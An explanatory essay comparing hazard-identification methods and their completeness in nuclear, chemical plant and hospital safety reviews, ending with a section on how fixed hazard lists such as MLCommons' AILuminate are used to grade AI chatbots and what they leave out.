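A master logic diagram starts from an unwanted outcome and breaks it down into increasingly specific causes until it reaches initiating events. It looks like a fault tree, but analysts use it to find and group events rather than to calculate probabilities.

In a hypothetical system for handling radioactive waste gas, a compressor pushes the gas into tank A. When tank A is full, operators switch to tank B and leave the gas in A for 60 days while most of its radioactivity decays. They then open a valve and release the gas through a pipe, a filter and a chimney. Tank B empties into the same pipe.

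- Too much radioactivity reaches the outside air
  - it goes up the chimney
    - the gas leaves too soon (an operator miscounts the days or opens the wrong tank)
    - the filter fails (it tears, or staff forget to refit it)
  - it escapes by another route
    - a tank breaks (the compressor overfills it, or a lorry hits it)
    - a pipe or valve leaks (a weld cracks)

The first division is certainly complete, since escaping gas must go either up the chimney or some other way. The lower divisions may be incomplete. Many things could break a tank, and the diagram includes only the two its makers thought of.

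In a HAZOP of the same system, the team applies the guide words to what each part is meant to do. The pipe from tank A is meant to carry 60-day-old gas to the chimney at a set rate.

| Guide word | Departure from the intention | Possible cause | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No gas leaves tank A | The valve sticks shut | Tank B fills up and there is nowhere to put new gas |
| More | Gas leaves too fast | The valve opens too far | The filter catches less |
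| Reverse | Gas flows back into tank A | Tank B's valve leaks at high pressure | Fresh gas mixes with old gas |
| As well as | Fresh gas leaves with the old | Tank B's valve leaks into the shared pipe | Fresh gas goes up the chimney |
| Other than | An explosive mixture flows | Air gets in and mixes with hydrogen | The pipe or tank explodes |
| Early | Gas leaves before 60 days | An operator miscounts | Fresh gas goes up the chimney |

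The last row was already in the diagram, but the leak from tank B and the explosion were not. They clearly belong under "the gas leaves too soon" and "a tank breaks", so the upper branches were sound, but the analyst had not filled in the lower ones. The diagram does include the lorry, which a team discussing the flow in a pipe would probably not think of.

### Lists of questions and lists of answers

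Guide words are also a fixed list, drawn up in advance for a whole class of systems. But analysts use them to ask what could go wrong in a particular system, whereas a hazard catalogue lists hazards already identified.

Questions are easier to transfer to a new design than listed scenarios are. Engineers can ask about "reverse flow" for any pipe that carries fluid, but scenario 15 on the fire list, in which the tank drains into the sump, is of no use to them if their reactor has no sump.

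Analysts can also check that some sets of questions are complete. The rate of flow in a pipe can be wrong only if there is more flow than intended, less, none, or flow in the wrong direction. This is clear without any record of accidents, but similar reasoning could not show that a list of accidents is complete.

But this method depends on what the team knows. Engineers who do not know that hydrogen can collect in waste gas may write "no cause found" beside "other than", although they would have learned of the hazard from a catalogue entry. The NRC notes the value of a trained facilitator, who can help members see how their own mindsets mislead them. Guide words also lead the team to examine departures from the design's intention, but not whether the intention itself is sound. If 60 days is too short for one of the gases to decay, the plant can work exactly as its designers intended and still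 release too much.

A catalogue can also contain questions, such as the fire list's general entry about valves that could divert needed water. Such entries probably stay useful longer than entries about particular valves.

The NRC's blank-sheet approach also makes some use of existing lists. One of the techniques in its appendix, preliminary hazard analysis, uses checklists, and the appendix also refers readers to a standard table of hazards such as earthquakes and high winds. Using a standard table seems sensible for natural hazards, because they depend much more on the site than on the type of reactor.

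A commenter on draft DG-1413 raised a similar objection, arguing that the NRC should describe the approach as a blend if analysts were going to consult earlier analyses and generic lists anyway. The NRC (2026) disagreed and defended a "two-phased approach", in which analysts search for hazards first and then compare their results with those sources to make sure that nothing is missing. The NRC is right that the order matters, but the term "blank sheet" exaggerates how little the first phase relies on lists.

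The same commenter asked for guidance on combinations of events, and the NRC agreed to add some. In the final guide, the NRC tells analysts to consider fires and floods started by earthquakes. The advisory committee had complained about this kind of gap in the 1980s. The guide also lists the double failure matrix, a table of what happens when any two failures coincide. For larger combinations, analysts still rely mainly on fault trees and event trees. The NRC (2026) counted 915 comments on the proposed licensing rule that the draft accompanied, and its response lists only three about DG-1413, all from this commenter.

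### Which order suits which plant

The fire procedure for existing reactors reverses this order, starting with the generic list and then moving to a search of the plant's drawings. Both procedures use a list and a search, so the main question is how reading the list first affects the search.

Let *c* and *r* stand, as before, for the share of important hazards on the list and the share of the rest that a team finds after reading it, and let *s* be the share of the rest that it would find without having read it. If the later comparison picks up every listed hazard that the search missed, the two orders find

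list first: c + (1 − c) × r

search first: c + (1 − c) × s

Searching first therefore finds an extra (1 − c) × (s − r). The table uses the earlier invented figures, 60% for *s* and 20% for *r*.

| Hazards on the list, out of 100 | Found, list first | Found, search first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52 | 76 | 24 |
| 70 | 76 | 88 | 12 |
| 95 | 96 | 98 | 2 |

A full search takes about the same effort in every row, but it gains 12 times as much with the poorest list as with the best. This is the main reason to search first for a new type of reactor and to start from the list for a familiar one. Decades of operation will also have exposed many of the more common omissions for a familiar plant.

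The result depends on *s* being larger than *r*, and nobody seems to have measured either for safety teams. A list can also teach people what to look for, as the fire list probably did for engineers who were used to considering one spurious operation at a time. For them, *r* may well have been larger than *s*, which would make starting from the list the better choice.

Many new plants combine familiar and unfamiliar features. A small water-cooled reactor, for example, might use familiar fuel with an unfamiliar cooling system. Its designers could start with a hazard list for the fuel and without one for the cooling system, as long as they also searched for interactions between the two.

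### The case for starting from a list

Searching first is also difficult because designers need something to design against before there is a design to search. Fleming, Wallace and Afzali (2018), in *Use of PRA to Select Licensing Basis Events*, describe a method developed by the US industry for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. It begins with a list of events based on experience with all kinds of reactor. They accept that this list may be incomplete. The designers then build a PRA and use it to revise the list at each design stage. The NRC has endorsed this method as one acceptable way to select events, but advises designers who use it to search without lists as well.

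A search also takes a long time. Suppose a plant has 2,000 parts and a team applies seven guide words to three properties of each, such as flow, pressure and temperature. That makes 42,000 questions. At five minutes each, they would take 3,500 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time meetings. The team could skip many of them, but it would still spend far longer than a fire panel does on 89 scenarios.

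Searching first can also be unfair. Under the NRC's procedure, the applicant does the searching, and every event it finds means more analysis and perhaps more equipment, so a thorough company may have to do more work than a less thorough competitor with a similar plant. A common list sets the same minimum for both. It also makes reviews quicker and more consistent, which was one purpose of the Standard Review Plan. The comparison at step 24 makes the applicants' burdens somewhat more equal, but only where similar plants exist.

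Repeatability is another reason to use a list. Fleming and colleagues wanted a method that was "systematic and reproducible", and two teams that start with blank sheets may well produce different results. A list also preserves lessons from past accidents that a new team might not rediscover. All these arguments support using a list at some point, but only the savings in time and money depend much on using it first, because a comparison at the end can still enforce a common minimum and recover those lessons.

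### "Credible, realistic risks"

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is mainly about cost. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), he criticizes the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard to the cost. He directs the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to adopt thresholds that make safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks".

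A screening threshold need not conflict with starting from a blank sheet, because nobody can compare an event with it until somebody has thought of the event. The danger is that people will judge whether events are credible while the team is still suggesting them. Reactor vendors were badly wrong when they called a failed scram not credible. According to E&E News' *Trump forces showdown over nuclear regulation*, Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, said that the orders do not tell the NRC to change its safety threshold and "do not undermine safety". That may be true of the threshold, but a deadline can still leave less time to search for hazards.

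The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would carry out this part of the order. The agency unveiled it in July 2026 and expected to issue the final version in December, according to the news report *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*. A draft guide published with the rule contains numerical thresholds for sorting events into categories. The NRC would also stop requiring every applicant to analyse the sudden ejection or dropping of a control rod, which can make the nuclear reaction surge. Applicants could instead propose a different accident for the system that controls the reaction, which is in the spirit of the NRC's own guide.

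A frequency threshold can exclude a hazard even when analysts have found it. In Fleming and colleagues' method, the rarest category of events ends at a frequency of about once in two million years. A type of leak that happens once in a million years would therefore stay in the analysis. But if an analyst split it into four equally likely scenarios according to which pipe leaks, each would happen once in four million years and all four would drop out, although the risk is the same. According to the NRC's summary of their comment on an earlier draft guide, Denning and Mubayi warned that results could depend on how an analyst defines and groups scenarios. The industry's method reduces this problem by grouping similar sequences into families and also checking the plant's total risk.

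For reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has already tested, the order is harder to reconcile with a blank-sheet search, because it directs the NRC to look only at risks arising from the new use and not to revisit those the other agency has addressed. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes advanced reactors, objected that draft NRC guidance for these reviews seemed to call for a "clean sheet" selection of events as well as a comparison with the earlier analysis. It asked the NRC to clarify when a "delta" review, limited to the differences, would be enough. A delta review would avoid paying for the same work twice and is reasonable if the first agency searched well, but it will not find a hazard that the agency overlooked if that hazard is the same in both uses.

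The order also cuts the advisory committee to the legal minimum and requires it to focus on licensing issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". New designs should raise many such issues, but someone has to recognise that an issue is novel before the committee can consider it.

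## What expert reviews miss, and how the missing part is estimated

A team that searches for hazards before reading any list will also miss some. Nobody has a complete list of a real plant's hazards to check the team's work against, so researchers estimate its omissions indirectly. Some compare the hazards that several teams find at the same plant. Others check whether a team had foreseen the incidents in the plant's records.

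### Several teams, one plant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run comparisons between teams since the 1980s. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, summarises four about nuclear plants. In one, ten teams studied the backup feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in West Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). In the exercise on the reliability of systems, the margins of error that each team gave were much narrower than the differences between the teams' estimates.

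The centre then turned to chemical plants. Eleven teams took part in an exercise on major accidents between 1988 and 1990 (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000, *ASSURANCE*). Their results differed greatly, but the organisers could not trace the reasons in enough detail.

A second attempt, the ASSURANCE project, ran from 1998 to 2001. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, describe how seven teams analysed a plant that stores ammonia, a toxic gas, for a fertiliser factory. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places to unload ships and lorries.

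No two teams used exactly the same method, according to a shorter paper from the project, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues' *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*. Some used a master logic diagram to work backwards from an accident, some used HAZOP or a similar method to work forwards from faults, and some used checklists based on past accidents. Each team selected some scenarios that other teams did not, but all seven identified the events that the project considered most important.

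That agreement is only partly reassuring, because if all seven teams had overlooked a serious event, nobody in the project would have known to call it important. Lauridsen and colleagues also warn in a footnote that the agreement concerns risk calculation and would be misleading if applied to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they find hazards and ways to prevent them. For example, two teams can both write "tank ruptures" when only one of them has noticed the faulty valve that could cause the rupture.

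The differences between the lists are also hard to interpret. Most teams had already dropped the scenarios with the mildest consequences, so a team may have considered a scenario that is missing from its list. The teams also knew the plant less well than a normal review team would, because they visited it once, for two days, and afterwards had to send all their questions through the organisers. The organisers never published the teams' lists or their own detailed comparison, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the scenarios any two teams had in common.

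For the next stage, the organisers gave every team the same 11 scenarios. In one, the arm that connects a lorry to the plant breaks or comes loose. The teams' estimates of how often this would happen ranged from about once in 500 years to once in seven million years, partly because they had considered different causes. Even when every team lists a scenario, some of its causes may be missed by most of them.

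### Two workshops at a London clinic

A much smaller study does report the overlap. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) studied a London service where pharmacists look after patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They formed two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups worked on the same day with the same facilitators and diagram of the clinic's tasks.

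One group used HFMEA, a version of FMEA for healthcare. The other used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which the facilitator goes through the tasks asking questions such as "What if nobody obtained the list of patients?"

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other group | 11 | 14 |
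| Found by this group only | 33 | 42 |

The numbers in the middle rows differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other had listed as a single item.

The two groups also disagreed on the worst risks. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. The SWIFT group partly identified five of these and missed the other seven, including the risk that a patient does not understand a new dose.

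Only one group used each method, so the study can't separate the effects of the method, the time and the people. People alone can make a large difference. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and had few risks in common.

Both groups also missed problems that the clinic already knew about. Investigations of past incidents had pointed to poor communication with family doctors and other services, but the task diagram covered only work under the clinic's control, and the subject hardly came up. Nobody in either group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment in general, but left the subject out of the final results because it did not fit the procedure.

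### A method that looks for bad commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a different kind of diagram. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be people or machines, that send commands and receive information. For each command, they ask what harm could follow if the controller

- does not give it
- gives it when it should not
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
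- stops it too soon or continues it too long

They then look for reasons why this might happen, including a controller's false information about the state of the system.

In the laundry with the gas-fired tank, the thermostat is the controller and firing the burner is the command. An FMEA would show that the thermostat can stick. An analyst using STPA would also ask why a working thermostat might keep the burner firing. Perhaps the installer put its sensor next to the cold-water inlet, where the water is still cool when the rest of the tank is close to boiling. An FMEA would miss this because no part has failed. But STPA leads less directly to the tank's corroded wall, because the wall neither gives nor receives commands.

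Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. They point out that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness, and argue that only a whole-system approach can. The London results support their point about HAZOP and FMEA, but their claim about whole-system approaches is harder to accept, because somebody still has to decide what belongs in the system. An STPA of the clinic would have covered communication with family doctors only if the analysts had included them in the diagram.

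Hospitals have few chances to compare methods in everyday practice. Of the 62 radiotherapy studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 48 used FMEA and only 12 used two techniques. A hospital that uses a single technique cannot tell what another would have found. In London, the two-hour SWIFT session identified 33 risks that the longer HFMEA session had missed, which is a good argument for using two methods where the budget allows.

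### Checking reviews against incidents

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared two hospital teams' findings with incident reports. The teams had used FMEA to study how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Staff had reported 22 relevant incidents in the three years to January 2009, and the teams' analyses included the type of failure involved in 13 of them.

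In seven of the nine missed incidents, a patient did not receive a dose. This omission is surprising because it was also the most common type of failure in the reports. A team doing a HAZOP would have found it first, by applying the guide word "no" to "give the dose". The failure was already in the hospitals' own records when the teams met in 2009.

Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, did a similar check at a British cancer centre. Its staff had reported 38 incidents in two years of radiotherapy for lung cancer, and the centre's FMEA had not predicted 13 of them. Nine of the 13 were delays or problems with appointment times. In two others, staff had not taken a weekly image that the treatment required. Another was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

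Both teams therefore missed at least a third of the incidents, but neither study provides much evidence about rare disasters. The hospital staff rated the antibiotic incidents as causing minor harm or none, and only four of the 38 radiotherapy incidents counted as even minor radiation incidents. A team might reasonably have considered late appointments outside its task. Voluntary reports are also incomplete, because staff can report only what they notice.

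For chemical plants, the most favourable claim comes from Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs. It states that when a HAZOP was done well, later accidents can be found in the HAZOP report, but it gives no data. Its conditions include a fully competent leader, expert members, accurate drawings and a separate study of start-up, shutdown and maintenance. These make the claim difficult to disprove, because if an accident is missing from a report, the consultancy can nearly always point to an unmet condition.

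One of those conditions, that a HAZOP properly covers periods outside normal running, is still useful. The consultancy estimates that 70–80% of major accidents happen in those periods, and that more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited do not cover them properly. These figures are as unsupported as its success rate, and they go less against its interest because it sells the remedy. However, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues independently raised the same concern in the 1990s. For *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, they surveyed ten operators of offshore oil and gas installations and judged that some of their procedures did not cover these periods adequately.

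### What reviews of chemical plants tend to leave out

*PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025), an article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes ten common weaknesses in process hazard analyses, the industry's general name for HAZOPs and similar reviews. Miller and Lakhani are consultants too, and do not say how often each weakness occurs. Several weaknesses concern poor records, but others involve hazards that teams overlook or describe too vaguely to be useful.

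Some teams stop at an intermediate event, such as "potential overpressurization", without saying what it would lead to. A vessel at 1.3 times its permitted pressure may only bulge, while one at 3.5 times will almost certainly burst. Teams also forget to ask where a relief valve discharges. In the laundry, the valve that protects the tank could scald somebody standing beside it.

Expert reviews also often miss small leaks. Some vessels have a thin disc that bursts when the pressure gets too high, with a relief valve behind it. If the disc has a pinhole, gas seeps through and builds up between the disc and the valve. The disc responds to the difference in pressure between its two sides, so it may fail to burst when it should. A leak too small to hurt anyone can therefore disable the protection against a much larger accident.

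Teams also dismiss scenarios that need two independent failures, a habit the industry calls "double jeopardy". Engineers at nuclear plants made a similar assumption when they considered spurious operations one at a time. Miller and Lakhani object that catastrophes rarely have a single cause. They propose assuming that the harmful event has happened and asking how the plant would detect and limit it. For example, a team that cannot think why a compressor would vibrate until it leaks can still recommend vibration sensors and gas detectors. This is one of the few techniques that offer some protection against unidentified causes, although the team still has to think of the leak.

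### Estimating how many hazards nobody found

Analysts can also use two separate lists to estimate how many hazards are missing from both. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones are in a second catch.

Suppose team A finds 40 hazards and team B finds 30, and 20 hazards are on both lists. Team B therefore found half of team A's hazards. If it was equally good at finding the hazards that team A missed, it found half of all the hazards there are. Since it found 30, the total must be about 60. In general, if the teams find *a* and *b* hazards, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

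N = a × b / m

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain unfound. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Both teams examined the same system and drew its boundary in the same place.
- A hazard that team A found was no more and no less likely than any other to be found by team B.
- Somebody can tell reliably when two entries describe the same hazard.

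Potts and colleagues applied the method to the London clinic, using a version of the formula with a small correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman:

N = (a + 1) × (b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

They counted each partial match as half a match and estimated a total of 190 risks. The two groups had found about 110 between them, so around 80 were still missing.

That number depends heavily on how partial matches are counted. The same formula gives about 150 risks, 46 of them unfound, if partial matches count as full matches, and about 258 risks, 141 of them unfound, if they don't count at all. How to count them is a matter of judgement. For instance, SWIFT participants listed staff being unaware that a patient needs transport, and HFMEA participants listed staff being unaware of any special requirement. When the two researchers first compared the lists separately, they agreed only moderately about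 what matched.

The estimate also excludes any hazard that neither group had a realistic chance of finding. Both groups used a diagram that covered only the clinic's own work, so problems with family doctors are largely missing from both the 190 and the lists.

Nobody can check the estimate directly, because nobody can count the clinic's real risks. Software engineers use capture-recapture to estimate how many faults remain after several people have read a program, and they can test the method by planting a known number of faults and seeing how close the estimate comes. A safety researcher could likewise build known hazards into an imaginary plant, but only hazards that somebody had already thought of.

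### Why a shared catalogue makes the estimate too low

The second assumption fails badly when both teams start from the same catalogue. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards and the catalogue lists 50 of them. Both teams copy all 50. Each team then finds 10 of the other 50 on its own, and two of these hazards are found by both teams.

| | Whole lists | Without the catalogue's hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Found by team A | 60 | 10 |
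| Found by team B | 60 | 10 |
| Found by both | 52 | 2 |
| Estimated total | 69 | 50 |
| Found by at least one team | 68 | 18 |
| Estimated number missing | 1 | 32 |
| Real number missing | 32 | 32 |

Using their whole lists, the teams would conclude that they had found nearly everything, when they had missed almost a third. Most of their agreement comes from having read the same catalogue. Removing the catalogue's hazards before the calculation solves this problem but leaves so few matches that the estimate is unstable. The teams shared two hazards that weren't in the catalogue, which gives an estimate of 32 missing. Sharing three would have lowered the estimate to 16, and sharing only one would have raised it to 81.

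In an exercise in PreventionWeb's *Handbook of scenarios for assessing major chemical accident risks*, eight teams from European authorities assessed two fictitious sites, all using the handbook's reference scenarios. Such an exercise can show whether authorities would reach similar decisions from the same scenarios, but agreement between the teams would not be evidence that the scenarios were complete.

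Two teams' findings can overlap too much even without a catalogue, because some hazards are more obvious than others. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards. Half are obvious, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each one. The other half are obscure, and the chance is 10%. On average, each team finds 50 hazards, 41 of which are found by both, so together they find 59. The formula gives a total of 61, which would leave only two missing, but 41 are missing and nearly all of them are obscure.

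This is also a reason to be cautious about the most impressive figures from Process Improvement Institute. It had pairs of expert teams carry out HAZOPs of the same unit. It reports that their findings overlapped by 80% and that each team missed 5% of the major scenarios the other found. If each team found 100 major scenarios, 95 would be on both lists, and the formula would estimate that fewer than one was missing from both. But experts with similar training may well overlook the same things.

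The estimate can also be too high. If a team of electricians finds 40 hazards and a team of pipefitters finds 30, they may have only five in common, and the formula then gives a total of 240. In London, the shared facilitators and diagram probably increased the overlap, while the different methods probably reduced it, so it is unclear whether 190 is too high or too low. In most safety reviews, however, the teams will have read many of the same standards and accident reports, so the estimate is more likely to be too low. It is best treated as a rough minimum, which means the team should keep looking if it suggests that many hazards are missing, but should not stop just because it suggests that few are.

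### What makes a panel better

The clearest evidence is about the information a panel receives. In London, the clinic had incident investigations that pointed to problems with other services, but the participants worked only from the task diagram. The hospital teams overlooked missed doses, although staff had reported seven of them. Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams need sources beyond their own experience. Reading past incident reports would be an easy start, and teams can repeat it as new reports arrive. In the radiotherapy department described in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, a safety officer checks new reports against the existing FMEA for failures it doesn't include.

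Rushton and colleagues argue that a HAZOP of an existing installation can find more common-cause problems than one done at the design stage, because the team knows the layout and has experience of running the plant. They also argue that a good record does not prove an old plant safe, because even 15 years without trouble provide little evidence about rare failures.

Some evidence suggests that the completeness of a review depends on who leads it. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compares 16 HAZOPs of similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia with the plants' drawings. The share of existing safeguards that the teams had listed varied significantly with the leader's experience. Safeguards are easier to count than hazards because the drawings show them all. A leader who overlooks a valve is probably also more likely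 to overlook a hazard, but the study did not measure that.

More time helps, though it is hard to say how much. Nine of the ten participants in London wanted more time. The radiotherapy team spent about 30 hours of staff time and listed 36 failure modes, while a team elsewhere spent 258 hours and listed 409. Part of that difference comes from how finely each team divided its failures. For example, Gilmore and Rowbottom counted a treatment plan that the machine cannot deliver as one failure, although it has several possible causes. Long meetings also tire people. In a HAZOP, the same hazard can come up under several guide words, which gives the team more chances to notice it but makes the work tedious. Only a minority of the offshore operators advised limiting the length of sessions, and even fewer required it.

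The evidence on who should be on a review team is mostly professional opinion. Miller and Lakhani want operators and maintenance staff on every team, because they know how the plant really runs, and would rather postpone a meeting than hold it without them. They also warn that junior members may keep quiet in a hierarchical team. This advice is sensible, but none of these studies changed a team's membership to see what happened. The antibiotics study came closest to a test when its researchers sent the finished analysis to 56 staff who had not taken part. Only three replied, all senior doctors, and one of them pointed out failures that the analysis had missed, such as not checking for allergies.

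Panel members can easily lose their independence if they see someone else's list before writing their own. At the cancer centre, the facilitator sent the other members a list of 34 failure modes to score, and they removed two and added four. The panel at Leibstadt, which also received the analysts' results in advance, added nothing. Members might have added more if they had written their own lists first, though the lists they received may simply have been good. Writing a list would take each member an hour or two, and comparing the lists would give the panel a rough idea of how much they had all missed.

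## Fixed lists of hazards in AI safety testing

Developers of AI systems use hazard lists to write tests, whereas nuclear engineers use the fire list to check a plant's drawings for the listed valves. An AI tester writes requests that invite each kind of harm on the list, sends them to the system and counts the harmful answers. Readers can easily mistake the resulting score for a measure of the system's overall safety.

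### From a category to a grade

AILuminate is a test of this kind for general-purpose chatbots. MLCommons, the engineering consortium that runs it, lists 12 categories of hazard and over 24,000 prompts (texts that a user sends to the chatbot) for each language. In June 2026 the English test was still version 1.0, which *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

Five categories cover physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction. Another five cover nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings.

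Each hazard category has a written definition of an unacceptable answer. For nonviolent crimes, for example, a tester might ask for a letter that would trick a pensioner into handing over their savings. The chatbot passes if it refuses or explains how such frauds work, and fails if it writes the letter.

Three contractors wrote the prompts. Some imitate people who ask outright for something harmful, and others imitate people who know a little about chatbots' safeguards. The consortium drew two sets of 12,000 prompts from the same pool, each with 1,000 per category. Developers can practise on one set, but the other is secret because a developer who knew its prompts could train a chatbot to handle those and little else.

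Several language models, which the consortium has chosen and adapted for the job, then judge whether each answer is acceptable, and people check a small sample. The score is a percentage:

S = unacceptable answers / all answers × 100%

For every grade except the highest, the consortium divides this score by a reference system's score. For the reference, it takes the two best-scoring small models that anyone can download and uses the worse of their two scores. The table shows the grades for a chatbot that answers 12,000 prompts, if the reference system gives 120 unacceptable answers (1%).

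| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all answers | 0–12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score | 13–60 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score | 61–179 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference score | 180–359 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score | 360 or more |

An overall grade can hide a serious weakness in one category. A chatbot that gives 60 unacceptable answers, all about suicide and self-harm, earns "Very Good" overall even though it fails 6% of the prompts in that category. Readers can find the problem in the category grades. The chatbot's grade for suicide and self-harm would be "Poor" if the reference system fails 1% of those prompts.

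The grades also compare chatbots with one another rather than with an acceptable level of harm. If both reference models handle defamation badly, a chatbot that is just as bad gets "Good" for defamation.

The automatic judges also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting acceptable answers. This error does not cancel out when a chatbot is compared with the reference system, though Ghosh and colleagues argue that it has much less effect on the grades because both systems suffer from it. Suppose the judges catch every bad answer but also reject 1% of good ones. A chatbot that really fails 1.5% of prompts would score about 2.5%, and a reference system that really fails 0.5% would score about 1.5%. The chatbot fails three times as often as the reference system, which should make it "Poor", but its score is only about 1.7 times as high, so it gets "Fair".

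### What the 12 categories leave out

AILuminate measures how often a chatbot answers test prompts badly, but not how often real users send such prompts or how much harm the answers do. An answer that helps someone make nerve gas counts the same as one that gives a share tip without a warning. Ghosh and colleagues say that its list of hazards is for sorting hazardous content, not for assessing the risk of actual harm.

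They also state what they excluded. Prompts cannot test for environmental damage. Bias is not one of the 12 categories, although a group is working on a separate test for gender stereotypes. For specialised advice, the judges check whether an answer about health, money, law or elections carries a suitable warning, but not whether the advice is correct, so a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine can pass.

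Each test conversation is one prompt and one answer, so the test cannot detect harm that builds up over weeks, such as a chatbot gradually reinforcing a user's delusions. The test also leaves out expert attackers. In a pilot study for the consortium, the testing company PRISM Eval repeatedly adapted its prompts to the model, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Several leading models have earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack.

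Even a listed hazard is a broad class, like "pipe break" in a reactor analysis. Nonviolent crimes, for example, include crimes against individuals as well as financial, property, drug, weapons and computer crimes. An even split of the 1,000 prompts would give each of these six groups about 167. A chatbot could still help with a kind of fraud that none of the financial-crime prompts mentions.

The test also assigns each prompt to one hazard category, and a bad answer counts against that category whatever is wrong with it. For example, a prompt about defamation might produce an answer that defames nobody but helps with a theft. This failure would count against the overall score and the defamation grade, but not the grade for nonviolent crimes.

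Covering combinations of categories deliberately would take many more prompts. Twelve categories form 66 pairs, so 1,000 prompts for each pair would add 66,000 to the official set of 12,000. The 220 triples would add another 220,000. Ghosh and colleagues call this combinatorial problem crucial, but version 1.0 does not solve it.

MLCommons has since drawn up a wider plan with five kinds of rule that an AI system should follow, from protecting data to respecting users' psychological limits. Testers would check each kind in normal use and under attack. MLCommons labels all ten combinations "Testing needed", and AILuminate's safety and jailbreak tests cover only some of them.

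### Lists made for different purposes

Other lists of AI hazards are quite different, mainly because they were made for other purposes. In 2024 NIST published a profile to help organisations manage the risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks, the same number as AILuminate, but they include bias, environmental impacts and confidently stated falsehoods, which AILuminate largely omits. The profile pairs its risks with suggested actions. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 203 measures from it, more than from any of the other 12 documents they studied.

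The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks that other authors have already described. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) gives it over 1,600 entries. Someone writing a shorter list can use the repository to check for known risks, but it is far too long to turn directly into a test. It also lacks any risk that nobody has written about.

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of 12 companies track two to four areas of risk. The usual ones are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists almost the same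 four.

| List | Main purpose | Origin | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Grading chatbots | Consensus in an open working group | 12 categories |
| NIST generative AI profile | Helping organisations manage risk | A government standards body | 12 risks |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Collecting known risks | Published lists and frameworks | Over 1,600 entries |
| EU code of practice | Showing compliance with the AI Act | Experts drafting for EU regulators | 4 named risks, plus any others the developer identifies |
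| Developers' frameworks | Deciding when a model needs more protection | Each company's own judgement | Usually 2–4 areas |

The agreement on four catastrophic risks is weaker evidence that the lists are complete than it looks. The companies and the code's drafters presumably read much of the same research, so their lists overlap for the same reason that two review teams' lists do when both teams start from the same catalogue.

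Hazard lists can differ even when some of the same people work on them. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) grouped five earlier tests into six categories: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. AILuminate has no category for discrimination or deception, and HELM Safety had none for self-harm or privacy. Three of HELM Safety's six authors also contributed to AILuminate, so ignorance is unlikely to explain these differences. HELM Safety's categories probably reflected what its five tests covered.

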